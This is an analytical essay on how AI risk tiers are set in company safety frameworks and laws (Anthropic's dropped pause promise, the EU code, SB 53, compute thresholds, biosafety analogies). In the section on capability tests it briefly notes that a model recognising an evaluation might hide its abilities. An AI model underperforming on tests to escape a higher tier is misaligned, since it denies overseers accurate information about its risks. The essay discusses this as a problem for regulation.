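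None of the three schemes set a model's level by the amount of compute, and none used the developer's revenue at all. Anthropic's first policy used compute only to decide when to test again, which is close to the role Koessler and colleagues recommend for it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

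The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. It then sets out a safety roadmap and a system of risk reports, with rules for outside review, and covers the ASLs in an appendix. Anthropic revised the policy three more times in the next thirteen weeks, according to its list of versions, bringing the total to eight versions in under three years.

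In the thezvi blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. That last view goes too far, since in April 2026, two months after dropping the promise, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. But CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled this decision, and that another company might have decided differently.

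California's SB 53, which had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic made the change, did not prevent it. Anthropic had written a separate compliance framework for California, so the state was not enforcing the Responsible Scaling Policy. Even if it had been, the company could legally have dropped the promise as long as it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

### Did the four-level drafts of 2024 copy Anthropic?

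The Gladstone AI action plan and the Center for AI Policy's model bill both had four levels, like Anthropic's first policy, which was published about half a year before them. The drafters may have copied that policy, although it left the details of its fourth level, ASL-4, for later.

The Gladstone plan could have drawn on Anthropic's safety levels, but the dates do not prove that it did. Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months on the plan, so they must have started long before Anthropic published its levels, though they could have added the tiers late.

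Their tiers also work differently. A model moves up the Gladstone scale by using more compute or scoring higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, whereas Anthropic looked for specific dangerous abilities. Harris and colleagues derived their example thresholds from the time a rival would need to catch up, which the ASLs did not consider. The top tier of the Gladstone scale was a ban, while Anthropic intended to build ASL-4 models once it had suitable safeguards.

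The Center for AI Policy's bill is a closer match to Anthropic's policy. It defined its levels partly by how dangerous a system could be and left an agency to define the top one, much as Anthropic had put off defining ASL-4. The second similarity may not reflect borrowing, since any drafter in early 2024 would have struggled to describe a level that no model had reached. The bill's compute threshold of 10^24 operations and its permits for hardware have no equivalent in Anthropic's policy.

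There is no clear evidence that either group took its levels from Anthropic. The shared use of four levels is weak evidence of borrowing, because biosafety rules also have four levels and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted uses of AI into four classes of risk. Both groups and Anthropic may have drawn on the same older practice of grading hazards.

GovAI makes the larger claim that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This is doubtful for the AI Act's two classes of model. Negotiators agreed on them in December 2023, when Anthropic's policy was under three months old and OpenAI's had just appeared or was about to. CSIS says the compute threshold in Biden's executive order became the negotiators' benchmark. The claim is much more plausible for the two state laws and for the code of practice that accompanies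 the AI Act, all of which came later and require companies to have frameworks.

Governments and AI companies influenced each other. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, and most of the developers' published frameworks came after that. CSIS describes the result as a "coevolution" of governments and companies, in which the same few firms and many of the same experts advised everyone involved. For example, Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California expert report and was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the European code.

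### The European code's risk tiers

The EU's code of practice for models with systemic risk makes the clearest legal use of company-written levels. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider must "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what a model can do, and include at least one higher than the model has reached. A provider may use other criteria for some risks the code does not list.

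Suppose a provider defines three tiers for biological weapons. A model in the lowest tier adds little to what a search engine offers, one in the middle tier saves a trained biologist months of work, and one in the top tier could guide a novice through the whole process. The provider's current model is in the lowest tier. The provider's framework must describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the provider will have a model that reaches the middle tier.

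When a new model reaches the middle tier, the provider must judge by its own published criteria whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. If the risk is too high, the provider must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, add safeguards, and reassess the risk. It can proceed only once it finds the risk acceptable.

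This is the if-then structure of the company policies, with two additions. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that the code also asks companies to estimate the actual risk, whereas they had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. And a company that signs the code can't just abandon the scheme, as it could a voluntary policy. It would have to find another way to satisfy the Commission.

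The code lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues that fixing the criteria in advance at least stops a provider from relaxing them when it wants to release a model. The provider must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Since notification can come before training ends, the first deadline may fall well before the final tests. But a provider can still update its framework later, even after it knows the test results, if it records what it changed and why. The AI Office would see a late change made to suit a release, but it would have to be willing to object.

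### Thresholds in American law

SB 53 requires less. A large frontier developer must define and assess thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. According to *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins, these "may include multi-tiered thresholds". The tiers are therefore optional, so a developer with a single threshold, or a very high one, can comply. The New York State Senate text imposes nearly the same duty and refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer".

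In July 2025 an Assembly committee proposed adding "capability thresholds" to SB 53. Anthropic had used that term since 2024, but so had academics, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) credits the expert report that Newsom commissioned.

Later changes brought the bill's wording closer to the companies' own. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators replaced the term "safety and security protocol" with "frontier AI framework", already the title of Meta's own policy. They also deleted a requirement to describe testing procedures "in specific detail" and added one to explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which it and its competitors helped to set.

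The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require large developers to identify the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer" and explain how an outside party assesses the chance that a model will exceed them. The bill's federal minimum requirements for frameworks would have to cover these thresholds, so an official could reject a threshold set too high for any model to reach.

### What do the companies' frameworks promise?

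If a law relies on company frameworks, their content matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

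They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

These figures need some care. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies, and their criteria follow a framework that SaferAI staff had helped to write. They scored what the documents promise, which may be more or less than what the companies do, so a score of 34 percent does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what it should. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The study came out before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the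 score describes a version that still contained the promise to pause.

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most said that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Seven scored zero on internal audit. Several measured their risks against those of their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

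This vagueness is a serious problem for SB 53, which relies on penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. For example, two companies might each have a model that reaches a threshold for help with biological weapons. The first has promised not to release such a model until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards, while the second has said that it may consider further testing, as appropriate. If both release their models without any tests, the first has probably broken the law and the second probably hasn't. Lawyers therefore have good reason to recommend the weaker wording.

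Stelling and colleagues similarly find that the frameworks are better suited to a company's internal learning than to outside accountability, and note that it is still unclear what would violate SB 53. The audit Illinois requires will not solve this, since it mainly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. The European code does better by requiring measurable tiers.

A regulator could also use the study to write the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements, by taking the best existing commitment on each criterion and requiring it of every large developer. The resulting framework would score 51 percent, almost three times the median, and at least one company would already have made each commitment in writing. Companies could still object that a commitment that is practical for one of them is impractical for another.

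### What the companies asked for

Companies have disagreed about how strict the law should be. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed that legislators adopt a transparency framework covering only the largest developers and systems. CSIS compared nine schemes and counted this one among the lightest. Anthropic suggested that the law might exempt companies with annual revenue below about $100 million, and later that month the California committee proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53.

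This is the best evidence that a company influenced the design of a legal tier, but it is circumstantial. The committee said it wanted to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the $100 million figure was already familiar in Sacramento because SB 1047 had used it as a threshold for training costs. The final law raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, away from Anthropic's suggestion.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, asking Congress to adopt the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override them. Under the blueprint, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would evaluate frontier models before release, and large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI also writes that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". Khan (2026) reviews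 the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology.

Khan finds that the blueprint's details leave companies a good deal of control. Each would write its own framework and reports, and decide what to redact. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. The blueprint doesn't define the "severe risk" that triggers many of the duties or the threshold for the top tier. Without that threshold, Khan cannot tell whether the audits and evaluations would spare start-ups or burden any that tried to develop frontier models.

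Eight days later Anthropic published a much stricter proposal, modelled on aviation regulation, under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. This went much further than the disclosure rules Anthropic had suggested a year earlier. The two companies disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a model, so it is hard to speak of a single industry position.

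### Did the regulated firms write their own rules?

The best evidence for this charge is the set of provisions that legislators abandoned. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Amid industry opposition, legislators dropped mandatory outside assessments from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, along with New York's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. No state has revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. The remaining provisions mostly require developers to do what the leading companies already said they did.

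However, the companies did not get everything they wanted. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and two industry groups opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and several trade associations opposed it unless it was amended. Illinois kept its audit requirement. The European code calls for risk estimates that many providers had not been making, and its drafters took comments from civil society and independent experts as well as from companies.

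The companies' defenders reply that nobody else knew how to write such rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues accept much of this in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators lack expertise and information, but also that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. They therefore recommend that the law begin with broad principles and become more specific as officials learn. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies apply the principles, and that governments urgently hire people who can do this.

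California adopted only part of this advice. Its law lets companies decide how to manage their risks, but does not assign any official to judge whether their thresholds are reasonable. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans.

Developers' expertise can also be a reason to defer to them less, because a company that knows more than its regulator should have to share what it knows. The California expert report, which the committee quotes, says that AI labs have the most complete information about their models' risks. It compares them with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it.

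Developers understand their models best, which justifies letting them design the tests and propose the thresholds. But how much danger the public must accept is a political question that requires little knowledge of machine learning, so their expertise is no reason to let them decide it. Aircraft makers know more than officials about how wings fail, but the American government still sets the limit on how often they may fail. SB 53 and the European code mostly let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act would take that decision away from the very largest developers, although its test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk is loose.

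## Does training compute put models in the right tier?

The schemes disagree about how to classify Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The table applies each scheme as if it had been in force when Meta published the model's weights in July 2024.

| Scheme | Deciding test | Result for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI action plan (example tiers) | 10^25 operations | Nobody may build it |
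| Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft bill | 10^24 operations, or abilities near the frontier | At least monthly tests; probably also permits, which an open model could hardly get |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Meta may release it, but must evaluate it and reduce systemic risks |
| American state laws | 10^26 operations | No duties for this model |

In hindsight, a ban would have been a mistake, because the weights have been public for more than two years without any known catastrophe. But under the American threshold, Meta would not have had to test the model before a release that nobody could undo.

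Some of this disagreement is about how cautious to be, which no measurement can settle. The rest depends on how much can be inferred about a model from its training compute.

### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the use of compute with a chain of three correlations. Models trained with more compute generally have a lower "loss", meaning they predict text more accurately. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. The first correlation, which researchers call a scaling law, is the best established.

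Each of the three correlations linking compute to risk is imperfect, so the overall correlation is weaker than any of them. For example, if each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8^3, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

Supporters of compute thresholds have stronger practical arguments. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and its cloud provider can confirm the figure without anyone seeing the model or its data. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model, but it can sometimes lower a benchmark score without making the model less capable.

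A compute threshold also spares small developers, because training costs rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed that each chip rents for $1.80 an hour, while the earlier examples used $3. At either price, university groups and most start-ups stay well below both thresholds.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". It describes several techniques that produce a more capable model for the same counted compute, and proposes counting rules to deal with them.

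*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that until public agencies can evaluate AI systems well, compute and cost "may be the only tenable proxy available". The paper adds that misclassifying a model matters little when the only duty is to register. That reasoning does not support a ban on models above 10^25 FLOP.

### Smaller models that beat larger ones

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in the subject. Cohere also published a short version of the argument for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

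Much of that evidence concerns small models. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they compare models by parameters, while the laws count training operations. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes as much compute to train as one with 80 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, so a small model that beats a large one may have used as much compute or more. Still, Hooker is right that better data and training methods also matter, and a count of operations doesn't measure their effect.

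Training compute doesn't show whether a developer has made a model safer, either. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Hooker also found that the lower threshold Biden's executive order set for biological models erred in both directions. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but didn't appear much more dangerous than its predecessors. The threshold probably wouldn't have covered Galactica, a general science model that can work with biological sequences, because most of its training data was not biological.

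Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper misdescribes the laws, which they say mostly use compute to decide which models to examine more closely. That is true of the executive order and largely true of the AI Act, but not of the Gladstone plan's example ban.

The evidence against using training compute to assign tiers has become stronger since 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for its initial training if OpenAI had followed the pattern of its earlier releases.

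OpenAI did this by putting more effort into post-training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Post-training is all the training that follows the first long pass through the data, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Developers used reinforcement learning to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho, estimates that an ordinary model would have needed roughly ten times the training compute to match early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests.

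This makes Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only the compute used in initial training look dated. They made it because later stages usually took about 1 percent as much compute. The European Commission and California count later training too, which now seems the better choice. But this solves only part of the problem, because a computing operation in later training may add much more ability than one in initial training.

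Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can also make a model far more capable than one would expect from its official compute total, because the Commission's guidelines do not count the training of the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute.

Training compute does not include computation at the time of use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below a threshold might match those above it if its user lets it work for longer or make many attempts. However, a weak model eventually stops benefiting from extra time. The extra computation also adds to the cost of every use, which makes such a model expensive to offer to millions of people, but someone planning an attack may need only one good answer.

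A law could try to count this computation as well. The total would then depend on the user, so a developer could not know its model's tier before release.

### What 10^26 operations will buy in three years

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

after three years, which is below both the American threshold and the European one.

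A common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. It comes largely from a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses that figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets a similar result from the price of running models. It found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

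However, the 2024 study covered only initial training. Ho, who also worked on that study, now estimates the rate at about tenfold a year when post-training is included. This best guess, which Epoch AI published in February 2026, has an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The table uses the cost assumptions from the licensing example and does not include any further fall in chip prices.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Cost of the training run |
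|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's interval) | 1.25 × 10^25 | $21 million |
| 3-fold (common estimate) | 3.7 × 10^24 | $6 million |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10^23 | $170,000 |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's interval) | 8 × 10^20 | $1,300 |

At the low end, the model would still be in the EU's upper tier in three years. By Ho's best guess, it would only just reach the level at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose.

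These estimates are shaky. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, the total would be 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against this inference. Estimates of fast progress can also depend on a few inefficiently trained models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a gain of about sixtyfold a year. A reader on LessWrong objected that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which many people think used a lot of compute for what they can do.

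The bottom row of the table, in which someone matches today's frontier for $1,300 by the end of 2029, is especially doubtful because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a modern model design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Its experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so its conclusions about frontier models are extrapolations.

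Even the threefold rate is a serious problem for a fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a government would have to keep lowering its threshold as methods improved, and that no compute threshold would work once people could train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

The fall in cost matters less if a compute threshold is meant to find new dangers. Some cheap models are cheap because they were trained on the outputs of expensive ones, so the expensive models have to come first. A new ability is therefore still likely to appear first in a well-funded company's model. Other developers then catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best model with published weights had reached the level of cyber ability that the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. A high compute threshold can give officials early notice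 of a new ability, but it cannot identify everyone who will have it a year later.

### How many models are above each threshold?

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. It estimates that only two of them took more than 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The list ends in the first half of 2025. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch could not rule out that they reached it.

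Epoch's staff compiled the list by searching the recent releases of large AI companies, the top of several leaderboards and the most popular models on Hugging Face. Where a developer had published enough detail, they calculated compute from the number of parameters and the amount of data, or from the chips and the training time. For many other models, they estimated compute from test scores. This method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they test it on models whose compute is known.

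The number of models above each compute threshold has changed quickly. Using Epoch's data, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and none with more than 10^26.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had already counted over 30 models above the EU AI Act's systemic risk threshold in June 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributed a count of only 12 to an Epoch report of April 2026. In May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the number had jumped to more than 30 in twelve days. That jump did not happen, and 12 cannot be the total, though it may refer to a narrower group.

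The true number is now higher than 33. In 2024, developers announced about two models a month trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. At that pace, the total would be close to 70 by the end of 2026.

The best available figures for the 10^26 threshold are forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) centrally projects about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its cautious scenario gives about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. These totals depend on what counts as one model. Epoch counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but a regulator might count them separately.

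Outside estimates can be badly wrong for a single model. GPT-4.5's training compute is 6.4 × 10^25 operations in Epoch's 2025 list, but Park cites an Epoch figure of 3.8 × 10^26, which is about six times higher and above the American threshold instead of below it. This uncertainty is a problem for journalists and researchers checking whether a company is obeying the law, though not for a regulator with access to OpenAI's records.

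These counts show that a fixed threshold can include less capable models and miss more capable ones. Inflection-2, from 2023, reached 10^25 and is in the same class as the best models of 2026, although it is far less capable. GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 but would be below the American threshold if the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is correct. Including a less capable model wastes officials' time, but missing a capable one is worse because it may get no official attention at all.

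### Capability tests as a legal trigger

A law could instead assign a model to a tier according to what it can do in tests. Tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, and two models that could do the same harm would fall in the same tier even if one took far more compute to train. But testing comes late, and by then thieves may already have copied the weights or the model may have broken into a computer system.

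Test results are also easy to dispute. Suppose a law puts a model in the upper tier if it gives novices "substantial" help with laboratory work. Researchers give a written exam to 40 novices, half of whom may use the model. Nine of the 20 with the model pass, as do six of the 20 without it. The developer can fairly say that a difference this small may be due to chance. If the researchers repeat the trial with 400 novices and get the same pass rates, chance becomes an unlikely explanation, but people can still disagree about whether an increase from 30 to 45 percent is substantial, and whether the novices without the model should have had a search engine or an older chatbot.

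*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing each model with an appropriate baseline and leaving a margin of safety for errors. A law that specified both would remove some of these disputes. The paper also discusses deception during evaluations, which adding trial participants would not prevent. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, and a developer hoping for a lower tier has little reason to look hard for hidden abilities.

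Raman and colleagues note that capability is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. Still, the evidence supports using capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, if someone other than the developer can check the results. These tests cannot be the only trigger for duties that should begin before training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

Another option is "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the efficiency gain from better methods. If methods had become ten times as efficient since some base year, a run of 10^25 operations would count as 10^26. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. A regulator would have to choose a rate of progress, and Ho's interval implies a multiplier between 8 and 125,000 over three years. Companies could dispute the chosen rate for years, so the measure is unsuitable for a statute,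 though it is useful to researchers.

Hooker proposes an index that combines several measures of risk with compute. An index would be harder to game than one number, but someone would have to choose the weights, and a developer might not know a model's score until it was finished.

### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler favour using compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, and that more burdensome duties need a more precise measure. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and fully assesses the ecological risk only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

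Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a similar case. It relies partly on the claim that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, but GPT-5 is a later counterexample. Compute thresholds can still work despite some such exceptions if the first threshold is low. A model like GPT-5 could be below 10^26 operations and still be well above 10^25. A low threshold also covers some harmless models, which is acceptable if the only automatic duties are to notify officials and run tests.

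Under such a system, Meta would have told officials about Llama 3.1 405B before training it and tested it for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. If the tests had found nothing serious, Meta could have published the weights as it did. This is roughly what the AI Act requires, and it seems the most sensible of the four results in the table.

A low threshold cannot solve the problem indefinitely. If Ho's best guess is right, by the end of 2029 a developer could use only 10^23 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 to train today. More than 200 models had passed 10^23 by mid-2025, and no government could test every such model closely. Officials would need other reasons to select a model for testing, such as a high score on a public benchmark that is cheap to run, a large number of users or evidence that it was distilled from a frontier model. The European Commission can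 already designate models on grounds like the first two, but the American state laws give officials no such power.

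## What does biosafety law show about tiers with legal force?

Governments graded dangerous microbes long before anyone proposed grading AI models, and Anthropic adapted the name of its AI Safety Levels from biosafety. Biology has three systems that people often confuse. Risk groups grade the pathogen, and biosafety levels grade the laboratory's precautions. Select-agent lists name pathogens and toxins that someone might use to do great harm, and restrict who may have them.

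### Guidance, funding conditions and law

Risk groups classify microbes from 1 to 4. A microbe in group 1 is very unlikely to make people ill, while one in group 4, such as Ebola, causes severe disease, may spread through the community and usually has no effective treatment. Biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4, describe the equipment, building design and working practices a laboratory should use. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* explains that the levels correlate with the groups but are not equivalent to them. A laboratory may need more precautions if its experiments spray a microbe into the air, and fewer if it uses a weakened strain. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), a review by a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), oversimplifies this relationship by treating the two scales as matching one to one.

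Select-agent status depends on the potential for misuse, so it can differ sharply from the risk group. In Morse's tables, the bacterium that causes botulism is in group 2, whose members are unlikely to spread in the community, but it is also in the strictest class of select agents because its toxin could serve as a weapon. The tuberculosis bacterium is in group 3 but is not a select agent.

| System | What it grades | Force in the United States |
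|---|---|---|
| Risk groups | The pathogen | Part of the conditions for federal research funding |
| Biosafety levels | The laboratory's precautions | Guidance, unless a funder or regulator adopts it |
| Select-agent list | Pathogens and toxins, by their potential for severe harm | Law, with criminal penalties |

CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* defines the American biosafety levels and describes itself as "an advisory document", but others can make it binding. The first select-agent regulation incorporated an earlier edition, so laboratories that shipped or received those agents had to follow it.

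The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has its own guidelines for work with modified genetic material. NIH (2026) describes these as a condition of its awards. A university that ignores them can lose its funding, but a company that takes no NIH money does not have to follow them. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a broader policy that would also cover natural pathogens.

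European Union law gives the risk groups themselves legal force. Directive 2000/54/EC, which protects workers from biological agents, requires laboratories to handle microbes in groups 2, 3 and 4 at or above the containment level with the same number. A microbe that does not clearly fit one group goes into the highest of the possible groups. Member states write these rules into national law, so the rules also bind private companies. According to Morse, Germany also requires the equivalent of a security clearance for people who work with group 4 microbes.

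### How the American list grew

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. He used a forged letterhead to present his home as a laboratory. No American law forbade him to own the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The first list, with 42 entries, took effect in April 1997.

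Its main gap was that a laboratory had to register only if it sent or received an agent, so one that had kept anthrax in its freezer since before 1997 did not appear in the records. This became obvious in 2001, when someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories had anthrax, especially the strain in the letters, and CDC probably could not give a complete answer.

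Congress closed the gap with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people, such as fugitives, from having select agents and made it a crime to possess any biological agent without a peaceful purpose. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended registration to possession and use and created a parallel list for diseases of animals and plants. Everyone with access to a select agent must pass an FBI background check, and violations can bring up to ten years in prison, according to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010).

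These penalties can apply to people who mean no harm. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student, Foral, who kept frozen tissue from an anthrax-infected animal after his professor told him to clear out old samples. He thought this meant saving whatever he could use. Federal prosecutors charged him with unjustified possession of a select agent.

### Tier 1

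At first, the 2002 system applied the same controls to every listed agent. *Executive Order 13546* (Obama, 2010) gave two reasons to change this: security measures did not reflect the risk of each agent, and the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. Obama told the departments in charge to designate a top class, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties or similar devastation. He also asked them to consider shortening the list.

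Occupational Health & Safety (2011) reported that a federal panel had scored all 82 agents then on the select agent list against 20 criteria. CDC's final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), put 11 agents in Tier 1, including smallpox, Ebola, plague and anthrax. The Department of Agriculture added the viruses that cause foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, bringing the Tier 1 total to 13. CDC's rule also removed or exempted 13 agents and added three to the list.

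A laboratory with a Tier 1 agent must do everything that the ordinary rules require. It must also:

- assess people's suitability before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterwards;
- brief staff every year on how to spot and report suspicious behaviour by insiders;
- put three physical barriers between an intruder and the agent, and install an alarm;
- screen visitors and their vehicles, and limit access outside working hours;
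- enrol staff in an occupational health programme.

Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they arrive, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. Most of these duties address theft and misuse, since the biosafety levels already deal with accidents. The rules address insiders because the Justice Department concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a federal laboratory.

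### Nine years to list SARS

The 2002 Act requires officials to review the list at least every two years. But they took much longer to add the virus that causes SARS, which killed 774 people in the 2002-2003 outbreak. CDC proposed the listing in July 2009. Ten commenters from universities, companies and public laboratories objected that the burden would drive experts away from the virus and leave the public less safe. In a later round of comments, three others supported the listing. CDC agreed with the supporters, partly because there was no vaccine or proven treatment, and because people probably had little immunity to a virus that no longer circulated. The listing took effect in December 2012, more than nine years after the outbreak ended.

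The EU classified a related virus, the one that causes COVID-19, much faster. It put that virus in risk group 3 in June 2020, within six months of its discovery, although the decision concerned how to handle the virus safely and not who may possess it.

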